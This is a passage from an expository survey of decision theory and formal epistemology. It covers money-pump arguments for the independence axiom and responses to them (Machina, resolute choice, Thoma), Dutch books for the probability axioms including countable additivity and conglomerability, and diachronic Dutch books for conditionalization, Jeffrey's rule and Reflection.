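Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, derived independence without an exploiter. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, give a short version of the argument. It assumes that the agent is dynamically consistent, meaning that in every decision tree she carries out a plan that leads to the lottery she ranks highest, according to a single complete and transitive ranking. It also assumes consequentialism, which here means that her choice at a final choice point doesn't depend on the tree that contains it.

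Suppose an agent chooses A over B when that is her only decision. In a larger tree, she reaches the same choice with probability p and gets C otherwise. By consequentialism, she still chooses A. This plan leads to ApC, while choosing B would have led to BpC, so by consistency she ranks ApC at least as high as BpC. Together with continuity and a dominance condition, this implies that she maximizes expected utility.

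Hammond's own principle was broader. He concluded, in a passage quoted in McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), that the structure of a decision tree must make no difference to the consequences of acceptable behaviour. His argument requires a choice in every finite tree, and he also works with an unrestricted range of finite trees in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022). Someone who includes frustration in her outcomes can object that some of these trees are impossible, because "nothing, after turning down a certain million" can't be the result of a tree in which nobody offers her a million.

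Green (1987), in *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, asked when an outsider could profit from an agent's preferences. The outsider knows those preferences, can resolve a risk in stages, and can offer a swap at each stage. Green assumed the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and respect stochastic dominance. If she violates independence, there is some risky position from which a series of swaps she would accept leaves her never better off and sometimes worse off, provided the outsider can observe how her original risk turns out. No such series exists if she satisfies independence.

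However, someone who starts with a sure sum of money can lose in this way only if she prefers some mixture of two lotteries to both of them. For example, suppose she values each of two lotteries at $90 but a coin toss between them at $100. She would pay $100 for the toss and then sell whichever lottery she won for $90.

Buchak's agent, with r(p) = p², never prefers a mixture to both of its parts, so Green's outsider could not exploit her when she starts with $1 million for certain. Gustafsson's dealer can, but only because she looks ahead, whereas Green's agent judges each swap as it comes.

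### Accepting the payment

Like the candidate with cyclic preferences, Buchak's agent could reply that paying is the best she can do given what she would choose later. People often pay to avoid temptation. But unlike Ulysses, she doesn't expect her desires to change, and she pays to avoid a free offer she would gladly accept. Gustafsson again blames her preferences rather than the payment.

The 2026 forum post *On The Independence Axiom* claims that a chooser with foresight is immune to money pumps because she never makes a plan she will abandon. She does avoid such plans, but she can still pay for something she could have had for free. To keep the $1,000 without changing her preferences between the four lotteries, she must be willing to refuse the swap after the draw.

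### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, offers a reason to refuse it. He argues, in words that Gul and Lantto quote, that a risk that did not materialize is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", but is still relevant. When the dealer offers the swap, an agent who accepts this still counts the 89 tickets that might have come up. She therefore compares L₁ with L₂, rather than $1 million with G, and keeps her $1 million. Since she knows this in advance, she has no reason to pay at the start.

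The mother's case makes this attractive. Suppose the coin has landed in Abbie's favour. If only the remaining options mattered, the mother would again prefer tossing a coin to giving Abbie the treat, and she would keep tossing. She can sensibly tell Ben that he has already had his chance.

In the dealer's case, the view is harder to accept. Suppose two women each hold $1 million and can swap it for G. Tickets 12–100 would have paid the first woman $1 million and the second nothing. According to Machina, the first may keep her money because she prefers L₁ to L₂, while the second swaps because she prefers L₄ to L₃. Yet they have the same options and the same information about what could still happen. An agent who takes past risks into account also needs to know how far back to count them, since everyone has already survived countless risks.

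Gul and Lantto accept Machina's point but limit it. Suppose an agent faces a later choice in which her best original lottery is still available and every other option was also available at the start. She then has no reason for disappointment or elation, so choosing that lottery should still be acceptable. They prove that, for agents who are dynamically consistent, have continuous preferences and respect dominance, this condition is equivalent to betweenness, which means that an agent who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two.

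Betweenness is weaker than independence and allows Allais's choices, but Buchak's rule violates it. With r(p) = p², $1 million is as good as a 0.707 chance of $5 million, but a coin toss between them is worth only about 0.85 times as much as either. Someone who relies on Machina's reason alone would therefore need a different theory from Buchak's. Gul and Lantto think the remaining reasons for violating their condition, as in the mother's case, mostly concern fairness.

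Machina also objects that consequentialism is the dynamic counterpart of independence, which his opponents are trying to prove. But independence concerns a choice made while all 100 tickets are still possible, whereas consequentialism concerns a choice made after the dealer has ruled out 89 of them. Elga and Gustafsson observe that many theories that drop the sure-thing principle, including Buchak's, are compatible with ignoring possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. A pump that uses consequentialism therefore relies on a premise Machina rejects, but it doesn't beg the question against every defender of Allais's choices.

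### Sticking to the plan

McClennen's resolute chooser also keeps her $1 million, but because she planned to. Gustafsson argues that every way of making this idea precise fails.

If she refuses the swap while preferring G, she acts against her preference. A defender can reply that her plan leaves her with $1 million, while without it she would have paid the dealer. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but isn't a good reason to follow it after the draw. By then, the alternative to $1 million is G, which she prefers.

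If adopting the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer wants G, she has escaped exploitation by giving up the preferences that exposed her to it, which supports the money-pump argument. If the plan instead leaves her unable to accept the swap, planning must have a power that Gustafsson finds implausible. Changing her preferences or binding herself would also require an option at the start that the original problem doesn't include, and the dealer could make that option expensive.

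She might instead care about being steadfast. If so, this desire is part of her overall preferences, and she prefers "$1 million, having kept to my plan" to "G, having abandoned it". Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about a plan for its own sake once the reasons for adopting it have gone. Like his limit on redescribing outcomes, this view restricts what she may care about. A weaker policy of following her plan unless she prefers to deviate helps agents with preferential gaps, but not someone who prefers G.

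The objection to steadfastness seems the weakest part of his case. People care about carrying out their plans, and a theory that lets them care about almost anything else needs a special reason to exclude this. *On The Independence Axiom* defends resolute choice by comparing it with keeping any commitment that has become burdensome. Many such commitments are promises to other people or ways to build a habit. The agent's plan to refuse the swap is neither, so the comparison shows that her steadfastness is intelligible, but not that rationality requires or even recommends it.

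Chrisoula Andreou offers a different defence of resolute choosers, on which a whole series of choices can be directly assessed as rational or irrational. As Thoma explains the proposal, an agent should not end up in a worse "appraisal category" than she could have reached. If these categories are broad, such as good and poor, $1 million and $999,000 probably belong to the same one. The rule would then forbid a ruinous series of payments but not one that totals $1,000. However, the proposal conflicts with the common view that rationality concerns only an agent's attitudes at a single time.

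In her dissertation, Thoma also challenges the pump, by considering what the agent's preferences between lotteries are for. If the agent values a guaranteed prize for its own sake, and not just for the money it brings, then paying $1,000 for certainty serves what she wants and doesn't show that she has failed by her own standards. If she ultimately cares only about the money, then her ranking of lotteries is just one way of pursuing it under uncertainty, and others might serve her desires equally well. She can therefore rank L₁ above L₂ before the draw and still refuse G after it, without frustrating any more basic desire.

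In Thoma's view, the sure-thing principle, like transitivity, therefore applies only to agents who want stable dispositions to choose. That desire is useful to someone who has to make long-term plans or coordinate with others, but a person without it isn't obviously making a mistake. Gustafsson can reply that preferences already include everything the agent cares about, so she has no deeper standard that could justify refusing what she prefers. If he is right, a resolute chooser acts irrationally when she turns down G, but if preferences only summarize more basic desires, she may have no reason to take it.

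## Dutch books for probability, with finitely and infinitely many bets

Savage's theorem yields credences that obey the laws of probability, but only for agents who satisfy all his postulates, including the disputed sure-thing principle. The Dutch book argument is meant to establish probabilism, the view that rational credences obey those laws, from little more than the prices at which an agent would bet.

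### A price for every proposition

A ticket on H pays $1 if H is true and nothing otherwise. The argument assumes that an agent with a credence of 0.7 in H considers 70 cents a fair price for this ticket, so she would either buy or sell it at that price. If she sells it, she must pay the buyer $1 if H is true.

The simplest Dutch book, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, works like the earlier bets on rain. An agent with a credence of 0.51 in both S and not-S pays $1.02 in total for a ticket on each and gets back exactly $1.

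Probabilities obey three axioms. They are never below 0 or above 1. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", has probability 1. If A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their separate probabilities. There is a book against anyone whose credences break one of these axioms:

| Credences | Trades | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 in H | She pays someone 10 cents to take a ticket on H from her | She loses 10 cents if H is false and $1.10 if it is true |
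| 1.2 in H | She buys a ticket on H for $1.20 | She loses 20 cents if H is true and $1.20 if it is false |
| 0.9 in a tautology | She sells a ticket on it for 90 cents | She loses 10 cents |
| 0.3 in A, 0.4 in B, 0.6 in "A or B" | She buys tickets on A and B for 70 cents and sells one on "A or B" for 60 cents | She loses 10 cents |
| 0.3 in A, 0.4 in B, 0.8 in "A or B" | She sells tickets on A and B for 70 cents and buys one on "A or B" for 80 cents | She loses 10 cents |

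In the last two rows, the separate tickets on A and B together pay the same as the ticket on "A or B", so only the difference in price remains.

### Why credences that obey the axioms are safe

John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that if an agent's betting prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. This result matters because Dutch books would be a poor argument for the axioms if people who obeyed the axioms were equally vulnerable to a sure loss.

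The proof uses the same reasoning as the earlier argument about the agent with imprecise credences. Each bet at her price has an expected value of zero by her credences, so any finite package of these bets also has an expected value of zero and therefore cannot lose money in every state.

The blog post *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* presents a geometrical method due to de Finetti that proves both theorems at once. The method represents the agent's credences in S and not-S as a point. The correct point is (1, 0) if S is true and (0, 1) if it is false. The credences that obey the axioms are exactly the weighted averages of these two points, so they lie on the line between them. Our agent is at (0.51, 0.51), and the nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5). The bookmaker uses the difference, (0.01, 0.01), to set the stakes. He sells her a ticket on each proposition that pays one cent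 if the proposition is true. The two tickets cost her 1.02 cents in total, and together they pay one cent whether or not S is true. Multiplying the stakes by 100 gives the original book.

The same recipe works for any finite number of propositions. A negative difference means that she sells the ticket. If her credences are an average of the correct points, her gains and losses from any set of bets average to zero across those points, so she cannot lose at all of them.

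The converse theorem depends on what counts as a sure loss. Someone could give credence 1 to every tautology of propositional logic but only 0.9 to "if Bob is tall, then someone is tall", and sell a $1 ticket on it for 90 cents. We could strengthen the second axiom to cover all logical truths, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same problem would arise with "nothing is both red and green all over", which is necessarily true but not a truth of logic.

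### Is a credence a fair price?

Someone with a credence of 1/2 in rain may sensibly refuse to pay $5,000 for a ticket worth $10,000 if it rains. De Finetti therefore kept the stakes small, but Ramsey had already noted that people are reluctant "to bother with trifles". Measuring the stakes in utility instead of money would avoid both problems. But utilities come from a theory of preference, so the argument would then need much of the theory that it seemed not to need.

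Uncertainty about mathematics raises a deeper problem. A credence of 1/2 seems reasonable for an agent who has no idea whether the billionth digit of pi is even. But she knows that 50 cents is not a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is even, because the ticket is either certain to pay $1 or certain to pay nothing. Her credence also violates the second axiom, if that axiom covers all necessary truths. However, a bookmaker can reliably exploit her only if he has calculated the digit, and exploitation arguments are supposed to involve a bookmaker who knows no more than she does.

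Some defenders imagine that she has to post prices and let an opponent choose the stakes and the side of each bet. If he knows the digit, a price of 50 cents guarantees her a loss, while a price of $1 or $0 might avoid one. So she may have good reason to post an extreme price, but that doesn't give her a reason to be certain about the digit.

De Finetti avoided the gap between credences and prices by defining credences as betting rates, and dismissed talk of probability without such a definition as "verbal diarrhoea". Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, objects that this definition undermines the point of probabilism. He argues that the axioms are an interesting norm only because someone could strongly believe P without believing "P or Q" strongly enough. If beliefs can fail to relate to each other as they should, they can surely fail to relate properly to bets too.

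### Do prices add up?

The Dutch books against violations of additivity also require that if an agent ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another, she ought to pay X + Y for both. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* calls this the Package Principle.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He would pay $2 for either of two bets that might win him enough to buy a magazine, but he won't make both and risk walking home. Payment in utility instead of dollars would resolve this case, since the second $2 he stakes is worth more to him than the first.

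It would not help with people who make Ellsberg's choices, because they reject the Package Principle for a reason that has nothing to do with how they value money. They might pay $25 for a $100 bet on black and $25 for one on yellow, because they don't know the chances, but $67 for a bet on "black or yellow", which they know has a 2/3 chance of winning. The two separate bets together amount to the third, so these people would pay more than $50 for the pair. Anyone who assumes that the values of bets always add up has already assumed much of what the additivity axiom says about credences. Gustafsson's money pump against Ellsberg's choices does not use the Package Principle, so it is a better argument against these people than a Dutch book is.

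### Sure losses and sure gains

An agent can avoid every Dutch book by refusing to bet. Most defenders of Dutch book arguments therefore think the fault lies in being exposed to a sure loss, whether or not the agent ever suffers one.

Hájek pointed out that an agent who is open to a sure loss is also open to a sure gain. The agent who would buy tickets on S and not-S for 51 cents each would also sell them at that price, receiving $1.02 and paying out exactly $1. Swapping sides on every bet turns any Dutch book into a sure gain for the agent, and by the converse theorem, an agent whose credences obey the axioms can never get a sure gain at her own prices. One could therefore give a "Czech Book argument" that everyone ought to violate the axioms.

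Hájek's repair drops the restriction to bets at exactly the agent's own price. She should also accept bets that are better than fair, such as paying 60 cents for a ticket she values at 70 cents. An agent who violates the axioms still faces a sure loss, because the original book is still acceptable to her. Obeying the axioms still protects an agent from sure loss, for the same reason as before, but she can now make sure gains too. For example, someone with credences of 0.5 in both S and not-S would sell the two tickets for 51 cents each and make 2 cents.

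This restores the asymmetry but doesn't show that exposure to a loss is irrational. An agent may be confident that she will never meet such a bookmaker, or that she would recognize the book and refuse it.

### Inconsistency without a bookmaker

Ramsey thought the real fault was inconsistency. He argued that if people broke the laws of probability, their choices would vary with how their options were described. Our agent would pay $1.02 for the pair of tickets but only $1 for a certain dollar, although they are the same thing. Brad Armendt calls this "divided-mind" inconsistency.

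Not every violation of the probability axioms can be explained as giving one option two different values. Someone who has not heard of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem may be less than certain that the theorem is true without making that mistake. Christensen has a more general objection. We can imagine creatures that have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them thought P more likely than "P or Q", something would be wrong with its beliefs, and it would be odd to explain this by the bets it would make if it had preferences.

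He therefore locates the inconsistency in the beliefs themselves. In his view, a credence of 2/3 sanctions a bet at odds of 2 to 1 as fair, other things being equal, whether or not the agent wants to bet. If we can show by reasoning alone that a set of odds leads to a sure loss, the odds are defective, and so are the beliefs that sanction all of them. He does not claim that this is a conclusive proof.

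The bus passenger case is a problem here too, since beliefs might sanction two bets separately but not together. In 2004 Christensen restricted the premise to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. He argued that incoherent credences are defective in a simple agent, and that the same credences must be defective in anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the defect belongs to the simple agent's credences combined with her preferences, so it doesn't show that the same credences are defective in someone with other preferences.

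Patrick Maher raised a similar objection to Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who identify a credence with the odds that an agent considers fair. They explain fairness in terms of a basic notion of advantage to avoid mentioning preference or utility, and Maher argued that this fails. He had also questioned whether being committed to a sure loss is always irrational.

Despite these criticisms, the argument still shows that if an agent values bets by their expected value and her credences break the axioms, then there is a set of bets that is certain to lose even though each bet in it looks fair to her. This is a defect in how she values things, but the argument gives no reason why someone with beliefs must value bets by their expected value.

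### A ticket for every whole number

The third axiom applies to any finite number of mutually exclusive propositions. Countable additivity extends it to an infinite list. If A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are mutually exclusive, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Suppose a lottery has one ticket for each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an agent thinks all the tickets are equally likely to win. Her credence in each ticket winning cannot be a positive real number, because enough of them would add up to more than 1. So it must be 0. But she is certain that some ticket will win, and infinitely many zeros add up to 0, so she violates countable additivity.

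Howson (2024) sets out the Dutch book against her in *Beyond finite additivity*. Her fair price for a $1 bet on any number is $0, so she gives away a bet on every number. She collects nothing and has to pay $1 to whoever holds the winning bet.

De Finetti knew about this book but was not persuaded by it. He thought a formal axiom should not decide which numbers are likely, yet countable additivity requires some finite set of tickets to receive nearly all the probability. For instance, there must be a number N such that the agent is 99% confident that one of the first N tickets will win. He also considered the Package Principle only an approximation, since people dislike risk. It is good enough for defending the ordinary axioms, which takes at most three small bets, but applying it to infinitely many begs the question. He therefore called credences coherent if there is no finite book against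 them. Our agent passes this test because she may well lose nothing if she gives away only finitely many of the bets.

An agent with infinitesimal credences can still face a sure loss from infinitely many bets. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that God will choose one of infinitely many planets at random. The archangel Gabriel gives each planet an infinitesimal credence, and Satan offers him a bet on each. In the bet on planet n, Gabriel loses $2 if God chooses that planet and otherwise wins 1/2ⁿ dollars. Each bet looks favourable because its expected loss is infinitesimal and its expected gain is not. But if Gabriel takes them all, he is sure to lose $2 on one bet and win less than $1 in total on the others.

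### Infinite traps for agents who obey every axiom

A countably additive agent can fall into a similar trap if her utilities are unbounded. In a case from Vann McGee's paper "An Airtight Dutch Book" (1999), someone will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and offers infinitely many bets beforehand. The table gives the first four:

| Bet | Tails never comes | First tails on toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 |
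|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$1 | +$3 | | | |
| 2 | | −$4 | +$9 | | |
| 3 | | | −$10 | +$21 | |
| 4 | | | | −$22 | +$45 |

An agent who values money linearly finds every bet favourable. For example, bet 2 has an expected value of 1/4 × $9 − 1/2 × $4 = $0.25. But if the first tails comes on toss 2, she wins $9 on bet 2 and loses $10 on bet 3, a net loss of $1. Each of the other columns gives the same total, so taking all the bets costs her exactly $1 however the coin lands. McGee concluded that someone can make a Dutch book against you "if your utility function is not bounded", as the forum post *Trust in Bayes* puts it.

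Arntzenius and colleagues conclude instead that vulnerability to an infinite Dutch book does not show irrationality. In their main example, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from the Garden, and she cares more about staying than about any amount of apple. Whatever else she takes, she does better to take piece 1 as well, since a single piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number. The same is true of every other piece, but she should obviously not take them all.

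So she can consistently approve of each deal while rejecting the infinite package. With finitely many options this cannot happen, because some package is best, and that package must include every deal that is better to take whatever else she does. The infinite case therefore does not weaken Dutch book arguments that use finitely many bets.

If Eve decides about all the pieces at once, she can pick any large finite number of them, though she could always have picked a larger number. If she decides one piece at a time, cannot bind herself to a plan, and is sure that no choice will affect her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. They say that such people suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

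This defence may prove too much, because the candidate with cyclic preferences could also say that she would not need to pay the dean if she could bind herself to refuse his later offers. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that the defence has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and that we should reject it. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, emphasize that repeated dominance reasoning in such cases closely resembles having intransitive preferences, and show that agents with no obvious defect are vulnerable to a money pump.

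Gustafsson has to answer this because he himself infers irrationality from exploitability. He had already denied that foresight ever requires an agent to accept every raise in an endless series. In his Upfront Infinite Money Pump, the dean first offers to go away for a small fee, leaving the agent with her present salary. The fee is slightly smaller than the one she would owe if she accepted every raise, so she would pay it if she expected to accept them all.

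Gustafsson sketches a solution in which the agent discards any reason for choosing that she would no longer find compelling later. A plan to stop after a million raises fails this test because, when she got there, nothing would be special about a million and she would rather continue. A better reason is that she doesn't want to pay for what she could keep for free, which supports refusing both the initial fee and the first raise. She could also refuse each raise with some small probability, which would make it virtually certain that she eventually stopped, but she might be tempted to randomize again instead of stopping.

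If she refuses the first raise, she passes up a free dollar. Gustafsson accepts this because forgoing a benefit is not the same as being exploited. But it is awkward that she should stop before the first raise when stopping after it would leave her richer and equally safe.

### Two random numbers

Lotteries over all the whole numbers cause another problem, which does not involve an infinite package of bets. Suppose X and Y are the winning numbers in two separate lotteries of this kind. If our agent learns that Y is 7, she will be certain that X is larger, because X is 7 or less only if one of seven tickets won, and she gives each ticket a credence of 0. The same is true for any value of Y, but if she learns X instead, she will be certain that Y is larger, whatever X is.

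Her credences violate conglomerability, which is defined over a set of cases that exclude one another and cover every possibility. An agent's credences are conglomerable over these cases if, whenever her credences in A given each case all lie within a certain range, her overall credence in A does too. If hers were conglomerable over both the values of Y and the values of X, she would have to be certain both that X is larger than Y and that Y is larger than X.

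A bookmaker needs only two bets to exploit this. By symmetry, the agent should have a credence of 1/2 that X is larger, so she sells the bookmaker a ticket that pays $1 if it is, for 50 cents. The bookmaker then tells her Y, and she buys the ticket back for 99 cents. She has lost 49 cents, whatever the two numbers are. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a pair of bets with the same structure, and again say that a rational agent who cannot commit herself in advance may be unable to avoid the loss. De Finetti's restriction to finite books doesn't protect her unless he also excludes bets made at different times.

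She can even choose her credence that the winning number is odd by choosing how to group the numbers. If all numbers have the same infinitesimal probability, she can group them as {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on, with one odd number and two even ones in each group. Once she asks which group contains the winner, her credence that it is odd will be 1/3, whatever the answer. With groups of five that each contain one odd number, it would be 1/5.

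The example with X and Y uses credences conditional on propositions with a credence of 0, such as "Y is 7", for which the usual formula for conditional probability would divide by zero. The mathematician Lester Dubins found a case that avoids this. A number comes either from the infinite lottery or from a second source that produces 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. The agent considers the two sources equally likely. Every number has a positive probability under the second source and zero probability under the lottery, so whatever number she sees, she will become certain that it came from the second source. She knows this in advance, yet before she sees the number, her credence that it came from the second source is 1/2.

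De Finetti replied that such results are "called paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". Howson thinks they come close to contradiction. He proposes a rule weaker than countable additivity: if each proposition on an infinite list has probability 1, so does the claim that they are all true. Certainty in finitely many premises carries over to their conclusion, and the rule extends this to infinitely many premises. It rules out the agent's probabilities in the lottery, because the agent is certain of each ticket that it will lose but also certain that one will win. Howson leaves open whether we should also adopt full countable additivity.

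Countable additivity guarantees conglomerability when there are countably many cases, but not when there are uncountably many. Suppose someone throws a dart at a board and learns which vertical line it landed on. Each line has probability zero. If she has credences conditional on propositions with probability zero, they will typically fail to be conglomerable over some division of the board, even if her probabilities are countably additive. We could refuse to assign her these conditional credences, but then she would have no guidance about what to believe when she learned the line. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this option for that reason, and accept that a rational person's credences may fail to be conglomerable.

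## Dutch books for changing credences over time

The probability axioms apply to an agent's credences at a single time, so she could satisfy them today and again tomorrow with completely different credences, even if she learned nothing in between. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for changing credences, an agent who learns E and nothing stronger should make her new credence in H equal to her old credence in H given E. David Lewis devised a Dutch book against people who plan to break this rule, and Paul Teller published it in 1973, crediting Lewis.

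### Lewis's book

Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.5 that a patient's test will be positive (E), and a credence of 0.6 that he has an infection (H) given a positive result. She will learn the result and nothing else. Conditionalization requires her to move to 0.6 in H if the test is positive, but she plans to move to 0.5. A bookmaker who knows her plan makes up to three trades with her:

1. He sells her a conditional bet for 60 cents. It pays $1 if the test is positive and the patient has the infection, and he refunds the 60 cents if the test is negative.
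2. For 5 cents, he sells her a bet that pays 10 cents if the test is positive.
3. If the test is positive, he buys the conditional bet back for 50 cents.

She considers each trade fair when he offers it. The conditional bet amounts to two tickets worth 30 cents each. One pays $1 if the test is positive and the patient is infected, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The other pays 60 cents if the test is negative. After a positive result, the bet pays $1 if the patient is infected, and she then values it at 50 cents.

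| Trade | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet | −60 cents | 0 |
| Bet on a positive test | +5 cents | −5 cents |
| Selling the conditional bet | +50 cents | no trade |
| Total | −5 cents | −5 cents |

The bet on a positive test spreads the loss over both results. Without it, she would lose 10 cents after a positive result and break even otherwise. In general, the sure loss on a $1 bet is the gap between the planned credence and the correct one, multiplied by the credence in E. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the gap is again 0.1 but the credence in E is 1/5, so the loss is 2 cents. The agent in that example plans to adopt a credence that is too high instead of too low, so the bookmaker takes the opposite side of the conditional bet.

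In 1987 Brian Skyrms proved the converse. If the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another and cover every possibility, no such strategy can guarantee a loss for an agent who conditionalizes. Her later credences are her present credences given what she will have learned, so any bet that will be fair at her later prices also has an expected value of zero now. The earlier proof for bets made at one time therefore applies here too.

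Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that an agent with foresight would refuse the conditional bet, because she can see that she will sell it at a loss. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, finds Skyrms's 1993 reply to them compelling. The Upfront Money Pump also works here. Suppose the doctor already holds the conditional bet, and the bookmaker offers to leave her alone for 4 cents. If she refuses and the test is positive, he will offer her 51 cents for the bet, and she knows she would accept. By her present credences, refusing to pay is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 51 = 55.5 cents, while paying the fee and keeping the bet is worth 56 cents. She therefore pays to keep a bet she could have kept for free. Like the earlier pumps, this one assumes decision-tree separability.

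### Uncertain evidence

Experience does not always make an agent certain of anything. A faint line on the test strip might only raise the doctor's credence in a positive result from 0.5 to 0.8. Richard Jeffrey proposed that in such cases she should keep her credences in H given each result and reweight them. If her credence in an infection given a negative result is 0.4, her new credence in an infection is

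0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

Brad Armendt constructed a Dutch book in 1980 against anyone who plans to update differently from Jeffrey's rule. In Skyrms's version, the agent first changes her credences in the possible results and then learns the actual result. Suppose the faint line would also lower her credence in an infection given a positive result from 0.6 to 0.5. The bookmaker can sell her the conditional bet before she sees the line and buy it back for less if the result is positive. Skyrms proved that Jeffrey's rule protects an agent in this two-stage case. But *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (Gallow 2019) points out that the argument needs a further premise to cover someone who will never learn the result for certain.

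### What the book shows about plans

The bookmaker has to know before the test what the doctor will do after it. If he sold her the conditional bet for 60 cents and her credence after the test was 0.7, he would have to pay 70 cents to buy it back. Bas van Fraassen made this point in 1989, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument counts only against committing in advance to a rule other than conditionalization.

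A series of bets can guarantee a loss without showing that the bettor is at fault. In an example like one of Gallow's, someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain pays 60 cents for a $1 ticket on rain. A new forecast lowers her credence to 0.4, so she pays 60 cents for a $1 ticket on no rain. She is now certain to lose 20 cents, but she has done nothing wrong. The forecast might have raised her credence instead, and then she would not have bought the second ticket, so a bookmaker who knew only what she knew could not have planned her loss.

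The same is true of a doctor who has no plan, sees a positive result, rethinks the medical evidence and settles on a credence of 0.5. She has failed to conditionalize, but no strategy guaranteed the bookmaker a profit. An agent can even avoid a Dutch book by choosing her new credences at random, so Gallow's statement of the argument includes the premise that ideally rational agents follow some rule. If an agent is unsure whether she will carry out her plan, a bookmaker can sometimes exploit her by adding a side bet that he wins if she doesn't. But he still needs her to have a definite credence that she will change her mind in a particular way.

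The argument shows a tension between the doctor's present credence in H given E and the credence she plans to have in H after learning E. This tension is less like a contradiction than paying two prices for the same ticket at the same time would be, because she would pay one of the prices later. People who think that unplanned departures from conditionalization are also irrational need a different argument. Accuracy arguments defend conditionalization without bets, but many of them also evaluate plans.

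### Evidence that overlaps

Lewis's argument and Skyrms's converse both assume that the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another, as a positive and a negative result do. Gallow shows that when they don't, conditionalization itself can lead to a sure loss. Suppose an object is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and an agent gives each possibility a credence of 1/3. She will learn either that it is green or that it is spherical, but not both. If she conditionalizes, her credence that it is a green sphere will rise to 1/2 whichever she learns. She will therefore sell a $1 ticket on "green sphere" for about 33 cents now and buy it back for 50 cents later, losing about 17 cents either way. Some other rules avoid this loss.

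One reply is that she learns more than the colour or the shape, because she also learns which of the two facts she received. If the object is a green sphere and she was equally likely to learn either fact, her credence in a green sphere after learning "green" should be

(1/3 × 1/2)/(1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 1/3,

so it doesn't change and the book fails. The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. Matthias Hild and Miriam Schoenfield defend rules of this kind.

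Gallow answers that people do not always learn exactly what their evidence is. Someone who glances at a distant clock learns that the hand is within some range, but may not learn which range her evidence supports. Lewis described evidence that specifies the whole course of an agent's experience in full detail, and two different descriptions of this kind could not both be true. But a person who looks at the night sky does not usually learn that there are 1,157 stars in view.

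The example also creates a conflict between the Dutch book argument and conditionalization as usually understood. Imagine a second agent with the same credences who will learn the object's colour. Her possible pieces of evidence do not overlap, so according to the argument she should conditionalize if she learns "green". But according to the same argument, the first agent should not conditionalize if she learns "green". The right response would then depend on what else an agent might have learned, whereas under conditionalization it depends only on her old credences and the evidence she received. Anyone who accepts that such cases are possible must either limit conditionalization to evidence that does not overlap or deny that exposure to a sure loss is always irrational.

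### Reflection

In 1984 van Fraassen used Lewis's method to defend the more controversial principle, Reflection. It requires an agent's present credence in A, given that she will later have credence r in A, to be r. In effect, she must treat her later self as an expert. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up with a credence of 0.6 or 0.4, her credence now should be 0.5.

His book can be illustrated with a drug that Christensen imagined in 1991. LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose an agent thinks there is an even chance that someone will give her LSQ, and that nothing else could make her so confident. Given that she will be 99% confident, her present credence that she can fly is 0.01. A bookmaker can offer her these trades:

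1. For 1 cent, she sells him a ticket that pays $1 if she can fly. They cancel the sale unless her later credence in flying is 0.99.
2. For 49 cents, she buys a bet that pays 98 cents if her later credence is 0.99.
3. If her later credence is 0.99, she buys the ticket back for 99 cents.

If she takes the drug, she loses 98 cents on the ticket and gains 49 cents on the bet. If she does not, she loses the 49 cents she paid for the bet. She could avoid the loss by obeying Reflection, but then she would have to be 99% confident that she can fly, given that a drug will convince her of it.

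Forgetting causes the same problem. In William Talbott's example, someone who eats spaghetti one night in ten is almost certain that she ate it last night. She expects that in a year she will have forgotten and her credence will be 0.1, so Reflection requires her credence to be about 0.1 now. The problem can also arise without forgetting, as in Frank Arntzenius's example of a traveller to Shangri-La. Monks toss a coin to decide whether she goes through the mountains or by sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the journey with false ones of the mountains. If she goes through the mountains, she keeps her real memories, but once she arrives she cannot tell whether they are real, so her credence that she came through the mountains falls from 1 to 1/2.

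An agent can also expect someone to mislead her. In an example from Maher, she is 90% sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, but he is so persuasive that she will become certain of whatever he tells her. If he says "heads", the probability of heads is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95, because there is a 10% chance that he is guessing, and his guesses are right half the time. But Reflection requires her current credence in heads, given that she will become certain of it, to be 1.

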